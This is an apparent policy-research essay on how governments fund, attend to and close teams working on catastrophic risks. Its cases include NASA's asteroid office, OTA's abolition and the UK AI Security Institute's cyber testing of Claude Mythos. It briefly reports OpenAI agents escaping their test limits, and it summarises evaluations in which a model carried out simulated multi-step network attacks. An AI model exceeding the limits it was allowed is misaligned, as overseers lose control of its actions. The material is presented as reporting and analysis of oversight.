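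But as Dreier points out, the White House had already settled the 2014 request when the meteor exploded. The next request, the first that the explosion could have influenced, was for $40 million, slightly less than the year before. The one after that was for $50 million. If Chelyabinsk had been the main cause of the growth, those two requests should have been much larger.

The meteor could still have influenced Congress, which had yet to vote on the 2014 money. Congress gave NASA the full amount it requested, whereas in 2011 it had given little more than a third of what NASA requested. But it had also approved the full requests for 2012 and 2013, so it may well have done the same without the meteor.

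Expert reports are another possible explanation. In early 2010, at about the time of the first big request, a National Research Council study set out what a larger search budget could buy. In 2019 another National Academies study endorsed an infrared space telescope. SpacePolicyOnline credits that study and the enthusiasm of Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, with getting NEO Surveyor started. The first report came out so close to the change in plans for astronauts that their effects can't be separated using the budget figures. The two may also have reinforced each other, since a respectable scientific case helps even an agency that wants to spend money for its own reasons.

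In 2022, NASA requested only $39.9 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope for 2023, although it had expected to need $174.2 million and the project had no technical problems. The telescope ended up with $90 million. The low request fits the argument in Dreier's (2023) *How NASA’s Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%* that asteroid work no longer served any of NASA's other interests once its plans for astronauts had shifted back to the Moon. Lobbying may also affect such decisions. The National Space Society, which sent House appropriators a joint letter with The Planetary Society, presented the committee's support for NEO Surveyor as an example of what advocates could achieve.

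The argument fits later years less well. NEO Surveyor received $255.7 million in 2024, although NASA still had no plans to send astronauts to an asteroid. In May 2025 the administration proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 per cent, but requested slightly more for planetary defence than the programme received in 2024. Congress then gave NEO Surveyor $33.7 million more than the administration had requested.

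One likely reason is that NASA formally committed to a cost and launch date in November 2022. Cancelling the telescope after that would have meant writing off hundreds of millions of dollars of work. A 2022 law had also directed NASA to prioritise the telescope. Dreier's account therefore seems to explain how a small programme got its first large sums better than it explains how a large project kept its funding.

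### What the programme has achieved

NASA's most important result is probably its survey of the largest asteroids. Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can calculate where it is going. They have now checked most of those large enough to cause a global disaster, and they know of no object on a collision course with the Earth.

By April 2025 astronomers had found more than 38,000 near-Earth objects of all sizes, over 26,000 of them since September 2014. They had found about 45 per cent of the objects at least 140 metres wide, up from 24 per cent, but the 2005 law had required twice that share by 2020. The percentages are estimates because astronomers have to infer the total number of objects from the parts of the sky they have searched.

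The search has not been speeding up. Telescopes found nearly 500 objects of this size in 2014 and about 400 in 2024. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* puts the total at around 25,000. If that is right and discoveries continued at 400 a year, the share found would have reached about 48 per cent by late 2026, and NASA would not reach 90 per cent until about 2053. The date could be later, because the remaining objects are generally harder to find, or much earlier if new telescopes work as planned.

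In September 2022, DART hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one called Didymos. Astronomers could measure the effect from Earth by timing Dimorphos's orbit. The collision changed that orbit, and this was the first demonstration that a spacecraft can deflect an asteroid. DART tested one method on one asteroid, and deflecting an asteroid that threatened Earth would also require enough warning to build and launch a spacecraft.

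In 2014 NASA had no official procedure for warning the rest of the government about a possible asteroid impact. It now has to send a warning if an object more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. This system was tested in January 2025, when the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold for a possible impact in December 2032, and NASA notified American agencies and the United Nations. By the end of February, further observations had reduced the estimated chance to almost zero.

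The system only works for objects that astronomers have already found. In 2019 they discovered an asteroid 60 to 130 metres wide on the day it passed the Earth, well inside the Moon's orbit. A year later they found another, possibly as large as 200 metres, after it had passed.

### NEO Surveyor

NEO Surveyor should find many of the objects that ground-based telescopes miss. It will detect the heat that asteroids give off instead of the sunlight they reflect, so it can find very dark ones. A 6-metre-long sunshade will let it observe closer to the Sun, where glare prevents other telescopes from observing. It will measure heat at two infrared wavelengths, which scientists can use to work out an asteroid's temperature and then its size.

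The telescope has to find two-thirds of potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 metres wide within five years, and the goal is 90 per cent after 10 to 12 years. Global Science's *Un nuovo ‘investigatore’ di asteroidi* gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date, and NASA has promised to launch by June 2028. In October, NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade was ready. If all goes well, NASA will meet the 2005 target between about 2037 and 2040, at least 17 years late.

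Underfunding made the telescope more expensive. In 2021 NASA expected it to cost up to $991 million and launch in 2026. After the budget cuts, the estimate rose to $1.6 billion and the launch moved to 2028. The auditors blamed funding constraints. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, because the first estimate came before engineers had finished the preliminary design. But NASA's contractors had to renegotiate delayed work, and that alone added $136 million, more than the $84 million by which the project's 2023 funding fell short of what NASA had expected to need.

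### One civil servant and one contractor

NASA set up the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, after its Office of Inspector General had complained that one official was managing a loose collection of projects. A later review by the inspector general found that little had changed. In May 2025 the coordination office had one full-time civil servant, helped by one contractor. Including part-time staff, its employees amounted to about three full-time posts.

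The 2024 budget was almost $100 million for each of the three posts. This exaggerates the workload, because another NASA office manages the NEO Surveyor telescope. Without the telescope, the figure is about $14 million per post, still far more than the roughly $355,000 per person spent by the AI Security Institute, whose staff do much of the research themselves.

The office can be so small because other institutions do most of the work:

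- The University of Arizona and the University of Hawaii run the main search telescopes with NASA grants.
- The Minor Planet Center, at the Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory, collects observations from around the world and calculates the first orbits.
- The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a federally funded centre run by the California Institute of Technology, calculates precise orbits and the chance of an impact. It also manages the development of NEO Surveyor.
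- The Applied Physics Laboratory ran DART.

NASA's Ames Research Center does some of the work inside government, by modelling the damage an impact would cause.

A very small internal team can therefore achieve a lot through outsiders, at least in a field like asteroid detection. Astronomers already had telescopes and knew how to use them. They can share their data freely, and anyone with a suitable telescope can check a discovery. Congress also gave NASA a target that it could easily pass on to a university. A government would find it much harder to buy research on engineered pathogens this way, because much of the information is secret and there is no agreed list of things to find.

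### What the auditors thought was at risk

The auditors' main concern was planning. NASA's planetary defence strategy has 8 goals and 42 actions, and the office did not have enough people to oversee them all. NASA had little or no way to measure progress on four of the goals, and some other NASA offices did not know they had a role in the strategy. The auditors did not find that the shortage of staff had caused NASA to miss an asteroid or lose a mission.

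The office also had no detailed plan for after NEO Surveyor. Its managers wanted to see one before committing money, but the office found it hard to write one without knowing how much money to expect. NASA projected in 2025 that the planetary defence budget would fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028. Most of that drop comes from the end of NEO Surveyor's construction, and funding for everything else would rise slightly. But the projection leaves no room for a new mission, such as the one scientists have recommended to quickly inspect a threatening asteroid.

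Because NASA relies on outside institutions, someone has to notice when their equipment and staff need replacing. The equipment NASA uses for its surveys is on average more than 21 years old, and one observatory in Hawaii needs to replace two cameras. In Arizona, many of the small team who run the search may soon retire, and their grants are not set up to cover training successors. NEO Surveyor and the new Rubin Observatory in Chile could increase the number of objects detected tenfold, but nobody had decided which older telescopes would do the follow-up observations. More staff in Washington could help with that planning, but replacing the cameras is mostly a matter of funding.

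The programme is particularly weak in radar, which can measure an asteroid's orbit very precisely within minutes. The large Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico collapsed in 2020. The main remaining radar, in California, spends most of its time communicating with spacecraft and can study only 40 to 60 near-Earth objects a year. NASA planned to take it out of service for two years of maintenance from 2026.

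NASA already knew about its staffing problem. Its policy office drafted a critical report in July 2023 but never released it, because staff there expected senior managers to object. The coordinating office proposed new posts that September, but NASA had not acted by January 2025. NASA then closed the policy office, and Kiraly reports that about 4,000 people left the agency under a resignation scheme. Managers can easily overlook a small office in a reorganisation of that size, and the coordinating office would have lost much of its knowledge of the programme if its one full-time official had left.

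In response to the audit, NASA promised to define a suitable management structure by March 2026 and complete a long-range plan by March 2027. The plan will probably come too late to affect the 2028 budget request much.

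## Do new teams and new money change what policymakers attend to?

Congress set targets for NASA's asteroid search soon after asteroids and comets had been in the news, but most of the search's money came later and for other reasons. Political attention and funding are therefore separate, though either could lead to the other. Politicians who worry about a danger may fund a team to study it, and a team that already has money may get politicians to think about a danger they would otherwise ignore.

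If attention leads to funding but funding does not lead to attention, a government will tend to create teams when it is already worried about a risk and cut them when the worry fades. If funding also leads to attention, paying for a team can help keep policymakers attending to the risk after that. The two effects are hard to tell apart because a terrorist attack or a new AI model can increase both attention and funding, making hearings and budgets rise together even if neither affects the other.

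### Two theories of how problems reach the agenda

Political scientists use the term "agenda-setting" for the process by which some problems, and not others, get serious attention from officials and legislators. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three mostly separate streams of problems, policies and politics. Officials notice problems through statistics, crises and complaints about existing programmes. Specialists work on policies, often for years before anyone wants them. Elections, new ministers and changes in public mood follow their own timetable.

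When the three come together, a "policy window" opens for a short time, and someone with a proposal ready can present it as the answer to a problem that has suddenly become urgent. Some windows are predictable, such as the yearly budget, while others follow a disaster.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), tried to explain why policy on most subjects hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. In quiet periods, a small group of specialists and officials makes policy on a subject, and everyone else leaves it to them. American nuclear power worked like this in the 1950s and 1960s, until critics took their safety concerns to courts, state governments and other congressional committees. Politicians can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so they underreact to a problem as it grows and then overreact when they notice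 it. The federal biodefence budget fits this pattern, growing sixfold in a single year after the anthrax letters.

Kingdon's account implies that opportunities to change policy on rare risks will be scarce, because these risks produce few crises and no regular statistics. A team would have most influence if it had a proposal ready for the next near miss, or could attach its subject to something politicians already wanted, as NASA did with astronauts. Baumgartner and Jones's account implies long neglect followed by a burst of money larger than the new information justifies. Organisations founded during the burst may survive after interest fades, but everyone else could then leave the subject to them.

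Both theories explain past events better than they predict future ones. Neither predicts when the next burst of interest will come, and after a law has passed it is easy to say that a window must have been open.

### How a team could raise attention or lower it

A team with its own budget gives legislators a reason to discuss its subject every year. The debate over CAISI's funding, for example, made members of Congress ask what the centre was for. A team can also brief ministers and committees, although it may have to compete with AI companies for that role. ThaiCERT's *U.S. Congress Accelerates Review of “Mythos” AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic demonstrated its new model's abilities at a closed-door briefing held by the House Homeland Security Committee.

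Published test results reach people the team never meets, as long as the government allows publication. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter in June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Staff who take roles in other offices bring their concerns with them. For example, Jade Leung's second role as the prime minister's AI adviser gave the AI Security Institute direct access to Downing Street when Mythos appeared.

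A team could reduce attention to a risk if other people assume the team is already handling it. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that most AI should be regulated where people use it, and then described the institute's role in building evidence. In May another MP asked whether the government would change a cybersecurity bill because of the new models. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) shows that Narayan began his answer by paying tribute to the institute.

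Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told The Logic that he had left a meeting with Anthropic "feeling confident" about the government's safety measures, and cited the Canadian AI Safety Institute. He said he had been confident before the meeting too. Some observers may also overestimate a testing team's power. MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) called the British institute a regulator, though the institute cannot block a release.

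These cases show that ministers can conveniently point to a team when someone asks for a new law, but not that anyone lost interest as a result. British legislators kept asking, and in June a minister again cited the institute's early access to Mythos in the House of Lords, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Experiments on whether officials use research

The best evidence that research can change a government's actions comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 1,818 mayors attending a convention. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had increased payment. The researchers asked municipal officials 15 to 24 months later whether their municipality was sending such letters.

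Attending the 45-minute session, which came with a printed summary, raised the chance by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 per cent. Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised it by about 4 points on average, which is still impressive for such a small intervention.

Hjort and colleagues found no increase in the use of financial incentives, another common way to get people to pay their taxes. The session therefore seems to have taught mayors about one useful tool without making them more interested in unpaid taxes in general. This is slightly discouraging for a catastrophic-risk team that hopes its briefings will make politicians care about a subject.

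In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials could exchange lottery tickets, with a trip to the United States as the prize, for the results of studies on early childhood programmes. They were willing to give up tickets worth about $36 on average. Those who saw a result shifted their beliefs roughly a third of the way towards it, though 28 per cent did not change their beliefs at all.

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied what governments do with ideas after testing them. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials of small changes to letters, emails and other messages, with help from a team of behavioural scientists. When the researchers later contacted every department involved, they found that only 27 per cent of the changes were still in use.

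| Difference between trials | Share of changes adopted |
|---|---|
| City revised an existing message / created a new one | 67% / 12% |
| City's contact for the trial still worked there / had left | 33% / 19% |
| Effect in the largest third / smallest third | 38% / 17% |
| Result positive and statistically significant / positive but not significant / negative | 30% / 25% / 25% |

Cities' adoption of a tested change depended far more on whether they already sent a message than on how well the change worked. Academics and behavioural specialists had expected adoption to differ by 11 percentage points between existing and new messages, but the actual gap was 55. After trials of new messages, cities that did not adopt the change generally sent nothing. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia, since an office that already sends a letter can easily change the wording.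 When asked what would help, city staff ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

A warning about a rare risk is usually more like a new message than a revised one, because no office has an existing routine to adjust. If the American result carries over, a team would do well to look for an inspection, exercise or safety standard already in use that could include its advice.

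Officials also have to interpret what they read. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments mainly at workshops held by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where 162 of 526 eligible people took part. They asked participants how likely they thought various effects of a development programme were, showed them new results, and asked again. They varied both the size of the effect and the uncertainty around it at random, and compared the answers with this rule:

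new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = v₀² ÷ (v₀² + v₁²)

Here v₀² is the variance of the person's earlier belief, which measures how unsure they were, and v₁² is the variance of the study result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 3 points, with a variance of 4, and a study finds a rise of 5 points. If the study's variance is also 4, k is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 4 points. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 12, k is 0.25 and the estimate should rise only to 3.5 points.

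Real participants responded too little to this difference in precision. They also changed their views more in response to good news than bad. Together, these habits could make them expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than the rule implies and give a range of likely effects 31 per cent too narrow. Showing them sample sizes instead of confidence intervals helped. Vivalt and Coville found the same habits among researchers, so the habits are not unique to officials. Hjort and colleagues found no bias towards good news among Brazilian officials, but their participants also gave large studies less extra weight than the rule would justify.

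Underreacting to precision could be a serious problem for catastrophic risk, where estimates are often very uncertain. A minister might treat a guess about engineered pandemics as nearly as reliable as a measured rate of asteroid impacts. The effect of a preference for good news is less clear, because the experiments concerned the benefits of programmes, not the size of dangers.

None of these studies directly tests how policymakers respond to research on catastrophic risk. Reminder letters are cheap, and a mayor can see within a year whether people have paid, but nobody can run a trial to find out whether a pandemic plan prevented a pandemic. More importantly, the officials in these studies were already paying attention. The mayors had sat down to listen, the cities had agreed to a trial, and the workshop participants had come to learn about evidence. The experiments therefore measure what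 officials do with research they are already considering, not whether a team can get them to consider a neglected risk in the first place.

### The response to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave only selected organisations access, because it feared attackers would use the model to find flaws in important software. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, the AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing.

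Six days later, the AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model had succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

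The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which proves that it could do the task, but with so few attempts its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The institute also noted that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

British officials used the test almost at once. On 15 April the technology secretary and the security minister cited it in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), as showing that Mythos was "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any earlier model the institute had assessed. They also gave the institute's estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months instead of every eight, which means growing eightfold in a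 year instead of a little less than threefold. The estimate is not in the institute's post of 13 April, so ministers may have got it from the institute directly.

Six days after the ministers' letter, the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cited the same test but called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Neither letter mentioned that the model faced no defenders in the test. The omission is consistent with people responding more to a headline result than to its uncertainty, but two letters are too few to test that idea.

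The response also went through existing channels. Ministers told companies to use Cyber Essentials, a government certification scheme, and mentioned a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Ofcom reminded operators of duties they already had. American cities were likewise much better at changing an existing letter than at starting a new one. Using existing channels was quick, and probably sensible, since the institute had itself recommended basic security measures.

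On 22 April, Jarvis (2026) announced £90 million for cyber resilience in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*. He mentioned the institute's test, but his most striking example was that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. That finding is not in the institute's results and presumably came from Anthropic. Fifteen days is also very little time to agree a new £90 million programme, so officials had probably planned at least some of it before the release.

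### Whether attention followed the test or the model

The American response shows that officials could become alarmed without the British test. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks on Tuesday 7 April, the day of the announcement and six days before the institute published anything. White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The same-day meeting suggests that officials had heard about the model in advance, perhaps from Anthropic, CAISI or both, so CAISI may have played a part that the public record does not show.

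Congress moved more slowly. On 13 May a bipartisan group of House members asked the national cyber director to prepare for large numbers of software flaws discovered by AI. The letter, published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), had 32 signatories according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and 35 according to MeriTalk. On the same day Senator Jim Banks wrote to five senior officials about the "new considerations raised by Mythos" (Senator Banks's office, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026).

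The British institute published a second set of results that day. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos had completed the company network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The American letters were sent the same day, so they can't have been a response to these results.

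An office responsible for a subject did not guarantee an orderly response. Lawfare described the Trump administration's approach to AI cyber risk as "whipsaw" and argued that the Office of the National Cyber Director did not seem to be using its expertise to coordinate the response. Axios reported that disagreement over how strict new rules should be had delayed executive action, which came on 2 June.

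Policymakers who paid attention to AI did not always pay attention to this danger. At a congressional roundtable on 16 April, members worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and about AI-made pornography, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. In Canada, a senator did ask about Mythos. On 21 April, the senator asked whether Canadian agencies could join Anthropic's testing project and credited the warning to the cybersecurity community, according to the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026).

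Counts of speeches would be better evidence than a list of letters, but the available counts are too coarse. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 parliaments and found that attention to AI rose between 2023 and 2026. They studied the politics of AI and work and compared years, so their results cannot isolate a few weeks in April. The rise also began well before Mythos. British MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

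I think the release of the model explains most of the attention, and the institute's work explains much of what British ministers said about it. Later episodes look similar. In September a Commons committee wrote to the AI minister after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits. American lawmakers expressed concern that month after industry warnings, but were unlikely to act before the midterm elections, according to reports collected by Rep. Lieu's office (2026).

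### How well the evidence supports each claim

There is good evidence that attention can produce funding, at least after a large shock. Biodefence is the clearest case, because funding rose within two years of the anthrax letters and nothing else explains so large an increase. In a 2007 study of American disaster relief, Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg also found that the government was less likely to help after disasters during the Olympics or other big news, when fewer people noticed them.

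But the effect is unreliable. Asteroids got attention in the 1990s without much money. IFP notes that the administration prepared its request for $27 million for CAISI before Mythos came out, so the request cannot have been a response to it. Nearly eight months after the release, Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for the centre. The British institute did get an extra £120 million in October, but by then there had been several other incidents.

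The evidence that funding produces attention is much weaker. The institute gave British ministers specific findings within days, which they used in letters, speeches and answers to Parliament. They probably could not have got an independent assessment so quickly from anyone else. Still, the American and Canadian responses suggest that British ministers would have noticed Mythos anyway. Stronger evidence would be a case in which politicians took up a danger because a team had warned them, without an incident or company announcement to prompt them. The institute's tests before April 2026 may have had some such effect, but nobody has measured it.

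### A study that could separate them

Mythos reached every country at the same time, but only some countries had an AI institute. Researchers could count how often each parliament discussed AI-enabled cyberattacks each week from 2023 to the end of 2026. If institutes raise attention, parliaments in countries with an institute should have discussed these attacks more in the quiet months before April, and their interest should have faded more slowly afterwards. If institutes reassure people, interest should have faded faster. Countries that founded institutes were probably more interested in AI to begin with, so researchers would have to compare each country with its own record from before it had an institute.

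Researchers using news counts to study this question would need to choose their search terms carefully. *The As-If Machine* (2026) searched 8,050,883 American news stories published over two years for coverage of two policy issues. Only 17 contained "satellite cybersecurity" or "space cybersecurity", about one every six weeks, so a weekly count for a risk this neglected would usually be zero. For science funding, adding three related phrases raised the total from 493 to 6,579.

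An experiment would give a firmer answer. Researchers could randomly split the 650 members of the House of Commons into three groups of about 216. The first group would get no briefing, the second would get a briefing on a neglected risk, such as a very large volcanic eruption, and the third would get the same briefing with an added paragraph about a government team that works on it. Researchers would then count how many members of each group raised the risk over the next year. If 10 per cent of members would normally do so, groups of this size would be large enough to reliably detect a rise to 20 per cent. A difference between the two briefed groups would show whether knowing about a team makes politicians more or less interested.

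MPs talk to one another, which would make the difference between the groups harder to detect. The experiment would also test only briefings, which are just one of the things a team's budget pays for. A university or the parliamentary library would be a better choice to run it, because a government team that experimented on MPs could look as if it were lobbying for itself.

To test the opposite effect, that of attention on funding, researchers could use Eisensee and Strömberg's method and compare warnings issued in busy news weeks with equally serious ones from quiet weeks. If the warnings from quiet weeks were followed by larger budgets, the extra attention would be the likely reason. Catastrophic risks produce few warnings in any one country, so the study would have to cover several countries and decades.

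## Why have governments closed teams that worked on large risks?

A government can close a team without announcing it. Legislators can stop funding it, a new administration can leave its posts empty, an agency can let a contract run out, or a reorganisation can move its staff into a larger office. American and British teams have ended in all of these ways, and officials sometimes denied that anything had closed.

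The best-documented closure is that of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress until 1995. OTA studied technology in general, but its subjects included missile defence, genetic engineering and climate change. The later cases all concern pandemics.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

In the 1960s members of Congress complained that they had to take technical programmes largely on trust. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who objected in 1963 that committees often got their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get early notice of the probable benefits and harms of new technologies.

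OTA's board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties in each chamber. The director also sat on the board but had no vote. A majority required seven votes, so neither party could reach a majority alone. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove them earlier.

The board or the chair of any congressional committee could order a study, and so could the director after consulting the board. A chair could ask for one alone, but the committee's senior minority member had to ask through the chair. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress’ Own ‘Think Tank’ Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* reported that studies began only at the request of both parties, but the law did not require this.

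OTA's staff then worked with contractors and panels of outside experts. Their reports set out options and the arguments for each, without recommending one. Over more than two decades, OTA produced about 750 reports, memoranda and other papers. In 1994, it issued 51 reports and its staff testified to committees 38 times, according to AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995).

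OTA's budget in its last full year was $21.3 million, which most accounts round up to $22 million. Its staff size is less clear. Congress capped its staff at 143 employees from 1985, but federal budget documents reported 197 people in 1994, and newspapers put the jobs lost at 200. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the budget documents had begun to count contractors, which would explain most of the difference.

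### Why Congress abolished it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress. Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion, and abolishing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would provide about a tenth of the cut. The new House never formally appointed its members to OTA's board, so the office lacked half of its official overseers when it most needed support. A House subcommittee voted to eliminate the office in June 1995, and it closed that autumn.

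Critics had complained for years that OTA was slow. A full study, with outside review, could take 18 months or more. Each Congress lasts two years, so a committee that ordered a study in its first month might have had six months left to use it. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after the decisions. OTA's staff partly made up for the delay by briefing committees and circulating shorter papers before a study was finished. In its early years, OTA had faced the opposite complaint, that it produced too many short analyses. An 18-month wait is a much bigger problem for a bill that is about to come to a vote than for a danger that will last for decades.

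The main argument for closing OTA in 1995 was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the House bill, argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office) could do the same studies, though he also said that OTA had done a good job. The argument was more than a partisan excuse, since Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, had raised the same doubt in 1979.

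But officials at the two agencies that were supposed to take over OTA's work said they could not do it. Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told the Los Angeles Times that his agency lacked the expertise for most of OTA's high-technology reports. A director at the research service said it could not duplicate OTA either. Both agencies were short of money and had a reason to avoid extra duties, but GAO's later record supports Bowsher, since it did not publish its own technology assessment until 2002.

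Accusations of bias against the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) centred on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of OTA of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Experts at the missile defence office and at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory also questioned the accuracy of an OTA study. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the study. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence.

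A neutral office will sometimes reach a conclusion that hurts one party, so a dispute over one study is not proof that OTA was biased. Heritage itself praised the office's independence and quality control. The complaint about who chose the subjects is more convincing. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so a Democrat chaired every House committee that could request a study. OTA could have studied each question fairly and still worked mostly on questions that Democrats chose.

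Hardly anyone mentioned bias in public when Congress decided to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Connie Mack, the Republican senator who led the Senate's side of the budget, objected that others did some of the same research and that some of OTA's topics weren't strictly technological, but he said he did not fault the quality of its work. Two other Republican senators, Orrin Hatch and Charles Grassley, testified in OTA's favour.

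OTA's small size may explain its closure better than any of the charges against it. GAO, which had a budget of $449 million, accepted a 25 per cent cut, asked only for two years to carry it out, and survived. The cut saved about $112 million a year, five times OTA's budget. OTA's director also offered to accept a cut, but abolishing a whole agency was a better symbol than trimming one, and OTA was small enough to abolish with little disruption. It was the first of several agencies that Republicans hoped to eliminate.

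Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, tried to save its work by proposing to move most of its staff into the research service, with 50 fewer jobs and $15 million instead of $22 million. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the House adopted a transfer of this kind. The committee rejected it because it thought the merger would substantially harm the research service, and the final law contained no transfer.

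### The partial replacement at GAO

Congress has never repealed the law that created OTA, so legislators would only need to fund it and appoint a new board to bring it back. In 2019 the House included $6 million for this in a spending bill, but the final act left it out. OTA's last full budget was $33.4 million in 2019 prices, so the $6 million would have restored less than a fifth of it. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025) reports that 34 representatives asked for the same sum again in May 2025.

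Most of the rebuilding has happened inside GAO instead. In 2001 Congress provided up to $500,000 for a trial assessment, and GAO chose to study the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. Outside evaluators liked the report but worried about combining "two necessarily different cultures", according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. Technology assessment involves judging what might happen, while auditors are used to checking what already has. A few years later the House rejected a proposal to spend $30 million on a proper centre at GAO. From 2002 to 2019 GAO published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year.

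In 2019, at Congress's request, GAO set up a larger science team. It grew from 49 people to more than 100 within about two years. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 assessments finished or under way since 2019. Several relate to catastrophic risk, including those on pandemic origins, vaccine development and tracing the source of chemical weapons.

Supporters of OTA still think its closure left a gap. *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (Behrens, 2019) quotes two Democratic congressmen who argued that the research service summarises and GAO evaluates, but only OTA anticipated new developments. GAO has since weakened that argument by publishing papers on emerging trends, such as gene editing and general-purpose robots. When GAO's team was two years old, the Foundation for American Innovation was more concerned that it lacked its own budget line and hiring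 powers and had to work within a cautious parent agency.

The parent agency also has political opponents. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted to cut GAO's budget from $811.9 million to $415 million. MeriTalk reports that GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, expected to lose at least 2,200 people, 63 per cent of the workforce, and much of the science expertise built up since 2019. The dispute was mostly about GAO's work outside technology assessment. The Republican chairman of the full committee accused GAO of pursuing "self-directed, liberal initiatives", while Democrats said it was being punished for investigating whether the White House had illegally withheld money.

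Congress did not enact the cut, and GAO received $811.9 million again for 2026. But its budget has not grown since 2024, while its costs have risen. Even with the 5.9 per cent increase that Brown requested for 2027, GAO would employ about 10 per cent fewer people than at the end of the 2024 fiscal year.

### Was the 2018 change at the White House a closure or a merger?

The dispute over America's pandemic teams began with an office in the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. The Obama administration had responded slowly to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. According to *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* (Morrison, 2018), the administration created this office, a directorate for global health security and biothreats, in the autumn of 2016 so that somebody with access to the president would be responsible for handling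 the next epidemic.

The directorate survived the change of president in 2017. In May 2018, a month after John Bolton became national security adviser, its head, Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, left and his post was eliminated. The Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed a new Ebola outbreak the week he left. Williams's *Head of Global Health Security Ousted from White House* reports that an NSC spokesperson described the change as a reorganisation. The White House said it wanted to streamline its operations.

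Hardly anyone outside Washington noticed the closure until COVID-19 arrived. In a March 2020 Washington Post article, *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it*, Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under Obama, argued that closing it had contributed to a slow American response.

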